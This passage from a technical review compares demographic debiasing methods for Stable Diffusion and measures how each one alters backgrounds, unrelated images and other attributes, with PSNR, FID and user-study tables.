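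$$\sum_g q_g r'_g - \sum_g p_g r_g = \sum_g (q_g - p_g)\,r_g + \sum_g q_g\,(r'_g - r_g).$$

The first sum on the right is the change due to the new proportions alone. The second is the change within groups, which would be zero under the reweighting ideal.

In the earlier white-coat example, turning men into women without regard to their clothing left white coats in 54 percent of all images, the same as before. The formula attributes a fall of 9 points to the new proportions and an offsetting rise of 9 points to changes within groups, because white coats among women rose from 30 to 48 percent. A developer may welcome that rise, so a change within a group isn't necessarily damage.

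The test needs many images when a group is rare. If the original model produces 20 percent women, 500 images contain about 100 women. If they are compared with the women in 500 images from a balanced model, a difference of less than about 11 percentage points in the share wearing white coats could be due to chance.

When the original and fine-tuned models generate an image from the same noise and the person's group stays the same, the target proportions didn't require any change to that image. The published CLIP-I averages for the text-encoder adapters and LightFair combine these pairs with pairs in which the person's group changed.

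### Backgrounds and objects

*Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* measures the background separately. Its motivating example is the prompt "face of successful man with his house". UCE and Interpret Diffusion, which adds a fixed direction to the U-Net's internal features, both produced more men who were Black or Indian. But they also changed the material and style of the houses, and the researchers saw some groups paired with run-down living conditions. This correlated content is especially harmful because a correction for race introduces a stereotype about wealth. The example consists of a few selected images, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

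For the measurement, a segmentation tool marked the people in each original image. The researchers then compared everything outside that area with the same part of the corrected image from the same noise. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). With pixel values from 0 to 255 and a root-mean-square difference of $e$, it is

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{e},$$

so a higher value means a better-preserved background. They tested 36 occupations with 160 images each. The table covers prompts that name a place, such as a nurse in a hospital. The deviation is the largest gap between any group's share and an equal share, scaled so that 1 means every image shows one group. The percentages convert the average PSNR into an approximate pixel difference, as a share of the full brightness range.

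| Method | Deviation, gender | Background PSNR, gender | Deviation, race | Background PSNR, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.71 | – | 0.55 | – |
| UCE | 0.49 | 16.8 (14%) | 0.41 | 17.8 (13%) |
| Shen and colleagues | 0.56 | 19.3 (11%) | 0.37 | 16.5 (15%) |
| Interpret Diffusion | 0.31 | 14.0 (20%) | 0.23 | 13.7 (21%) |
| Entanglement-free attention | 0.06 | 29.7 (3%) | 0.06 | 28.6 (4%) |

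Entanglement-free attention (EFA), the paper's own method, came closest to equal shares and changed the background least, so most of the background change under the other methods was unnecessary for changing the person. Concept Algebra's results on simpler prompts support this. The method barely affected gender, leaving a deviation of 0.59, with a background PSNR of 21.1. A version that explicitly steered toward "female person" or "male person" cut the deviation to 0.02 but lowered the PSNR only to 19.2, so most of the background change was already present without much effect on gender.

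EFA doesn't fine-tune Stable Diffusion's own weights. For each image it draws a group at random from the target distribution and adds that group's values to some of the cross-attention layers:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\left[\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}},\; a(z)\right]\right)\left[V,\; V_g\right]$$

Here $V_g$ holds the values for a prompt that names group $g$, such as "a female person", and the square brackets join two matrices. A small trained network $a$ uses the image features $z$ to predict how much attention each position should give to the added values. The predicted attention can be high where a man's face is forming and almost zero on the wall behind him.

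To train this network, the researchers generated images of each group and masked the people in them. The network learns to restore, say, a woman when the prompt names a man, and the loss counts only the masked area. Penalties discourage it from changing anything outside the person, or anything at all if the person already belongs to the target group. On the simpler prompts with gender as the target, removing the masks lowered PSNR from 32.5 to 29.3, and removing the penalty for unnecessary changes lowered it to 27.8. Both figures are well above the 22.6 for Shen and colleagues' method, so the masks aren't the main reason for the advantage.

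The likely reason is control over where changes apply in the image. Text-encoder adapters and edited key and value matrices change what a word contributes wherever the image attends to it, and Interpret Diffusion applies the same shift everywhere. A developer who fine-tunes the text encoder can use a preservation loss to discourage background changes, but the encoder has no access to the image.

When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the text encoder, race correction changed the background more than gender correction did, even though they had preserved the surroundings more strictly for race. Race correction also has to change more people, because equal shares on their test occupations require a different gender in at least a third of the images and a different race in roughly 63 percent.

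These measurements have limits. EFA trained on masks from the same segmentation tool that defined the background in the test. Longer hair can cover part of a wall and count as a background change. Neither PSNR nor the pixel shift used to evaluate MIST can distinguish a window that moved slightly from a house that looks poorer. Finding stereotypes such as poorer houses requires labelling the content and comparing how often it appears within and between groups.

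Other recent papers mostly give examples. In *FairImagen*, Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025) remove group information from the prompt's vectors and then add a random push along a group direction. For a CEO prompt, the images stayed coherent when only gender was corrected, but background and style became inconsistent when gender and race were corrected together. They attribute the inconsistency to the stronger random push. *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) presents selected images of CEOs, firefighters and nurses that keep their clothing, background and pose. *DebFilter* (2026) illustrates its method with a parkour athlete whose jump stays the same while gender and age change. Selected images show that the rest of an image can be preserved, but not how often this happens.

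### Prompts that have nothing to do with occupations

Unrelated damage from fine-tuning is easiest to find in images without people, because they have no demographic proportions to adjust. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* used 14,926 captions of photographs without people as prompts. FID here measures how far the resulting images are from the original model's, and the CLIP score measures how well they match the prompts.

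| Method | FID, gender | FID, race | CLIP score, gender | CLIP score, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 26.17 | 26.17 |
| UCE | 11.65 | 5.16 | 25.17 | 26.13 |
| Shen and colleagues | 1.92 | 4.12 | 25.79 | 25.78 |
| Entanglement-free attention | 0.23 | 0.13 | 26.03 | 26.21 |

Both weight-changing methods altered images unrelated to the demographic edits. The fine-tuned text encoder processes every prompt, but it was trained on prompts about people, so its preservation loss never directly protected images of landscapes or animals. UCE's edited matrices also act on unrelated words. Images matched their prompts only slightly less well, with a drop of about 1.5 percent for the text encoder and 4 percent for UCE's gender edit. FID measures shifts in a set of images, including harmless ones.

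Shen and colleagues looked at individual images instead. They drew 19 prompts at random from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' Stable Diffusion prompts. For each prompt, they generated six images with the original model and six with the model they had trained on gender and race together. About half the prompts involved people. The others included a squirrel in the style of the Mona Lisa and a dinosaur in New York.

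Most of the new images closely resembled the originals and fit their prompts. The main fault was an occasional loss of smoothness. A face generated for a prompt about the wrestler John Cena had an unnatural texture, and some cartoon illustrations became noisier. The model also seemed to depict the rapper Snoop Dogg less accurately. The lead author made these judgements from a small sample and cautions that they may not generalise. The original model sometimes produced unnatural images too.

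The faults came from a model whose U-Net was unchanged, so freezing the U-Net doesn't rule out texture damage. Changing the text encoder could plausibly have caused the loss of a celebrity's likeness, because the encoder turns the name into the vectors that guide the face. With only one example, this explanation is a guess.

*LightFair* repeated the check with 16 DiffusionDB prompts and six images each, and found the images almost identical to the originals. LightFair uses the original encoder for the first quarter of sampling, which probably helps preserve the layout. The test was also easier, since most of the prompts asked for animals, plants, landscapes, cartoons or art styles. One of the few prompts that clearly called for a person asked for a warrior girl riding a tiger, and the researchers list that image as an example of a non-smooth result. They couldn't tell whether LightFair had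 caused the fault, because the original model produces similar faults.

### Prompts that name a group, and what viewers notice

A balanced model should still follow an explicit request. *LightFair* generated 20 images for each of four prompts after gender correction: a male doctor, a female doctor, a fantasy portrait of a male with blue skin and gills, and a portrait of a female supermodel. None showed the wrong gender, but with only 40 images per gender, the true error rate could be as high as about 7 percent.

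Some prompts, such as "the Pope", imply a group without naming it. Fu and colleagues found that inserting group words into such prompts produced some images of women, whereas their own method still produced mostly men.

Besides fairness, the participants in LightFair's user study rated diversity and image quality on the same five-point scale:

| Model | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 3.1 | 3.3 |
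| Shen and colleagues | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Balancing Act | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Fair Mapping | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| LightFair | 4.2 | 4.0 |

*LightFair* claims the highest quality rating, but Fair Mapping tied with it. The original model came last for quality, although the automatic appearance score had put it well ahead of both Fair Mapping and the method of Shen and colleagues. One explanation is that participants who found a set of images unfair also marked down its quality. Participants agreed little with one another, so any ranking is uncertain. None of the three ratings measures whether clothing or settings changed.

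### Spillover between attributes

Correcting one attribute can also make another less balanced. When Shen and colleagues trained on race alone, gender bias rose from 0.67 to 0.74. With 60 images for each of 50 occupations, random variation would typically shift this difference by only about 0.02, so the trained model really was more skewed on those occupations, though a second training run might give a different result. Applying debiasVL to race raised gender bias even more, to 0.84, while UCE lowered it to 0.62. Training on gender alone hardly affected racial bias.

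One possible cause is that the model associates some racial groups with men, as Gandikota and colleagues found when they tested UCE.

The same kind of correlation may explain why joint training on gender and race lowered the share of older people from 20.2 to 14.7 percent. Suppose, for an invented occupation, that 80 percent of the images show men, and that 24 percent of the men and 5 percent of the women are old. The overall share of older people is 20.2 percent. With equal numbers of men and women it falls to

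$$0.5 \times 24\% + 0.5 \times 5\% = 14.5\%,$$

even though neither group has become any younger. A fall of the observed size therefore doesn't require any damage to how the model depicts age. Sorting the images by gender and race before counting older people would show whether this is what happened.

Spillover can also reach clothing and surroundings. In *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) tested ITI-GEN on Stable Diffusion 1.4. ITI-GEN learns prompt vectors for each group, and they used it to correct eight attributes one at a time: gender, age, ethnicity, body type, disability, emotion, clothing and environment. Across 26 occupations, the correction made other attributes less balanced in over 29 percent of cases. Random variation would account for some of these cases, but the result shows that methods that leave the model's weights unchanged also carry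 this risk.

They also developed a way to estimate spillover before correcting anything. To estimate how balancing attribute $x$ would affect attribute $y$, they generate images from prompts that name each group of $x$, pool them in equal numbers, and have a question-answering model label $y$. The effect is

$$\text{IS}_{xy} = w_y^{\text{original}} - w_y^{x\ \text{balanced}},$$

where $w_y$ is the distance of attribute $y$ from its target distribution, scaled from 0 to 1. A negative value predicts that balancing $x$ will make $y$ worse. For athletes, the value for the effect of ethnicity on gender was −0.40, because the images of South Asian athletes showed mostly men. For librarians on Stable Diffusion 3.5, more varied clothing made the emotions more varied as well (+0.31).

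These estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the changes Shukla and colleagues observed after actual corrections. That correlation is strong enough to help decide which attributes need their own targets, but too weak to replace measuring the attributes again after training. The estimates also rely on the assumption that a balanced model's images will look like those from prompts that name the group, whereas fine-tuning with a preservation loss may keep more of each original image.

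Shen and colleagues noticed a different side effect. After training on their mixture of prompts, the model seemed to produce more faces that blended male and female features than after training on one kind of prompt, though they give no count. LightFair also changes the text encoder, but its images of doctors showed no increase in ambiguous faces when measured with a classifier. The wider mix of prompts could therefore be responsible, since a single adapter has to correct very different wordings. But the two observations aren't directly comparable, because a classifier can assign high confidence to a face that a person would see as mixed.
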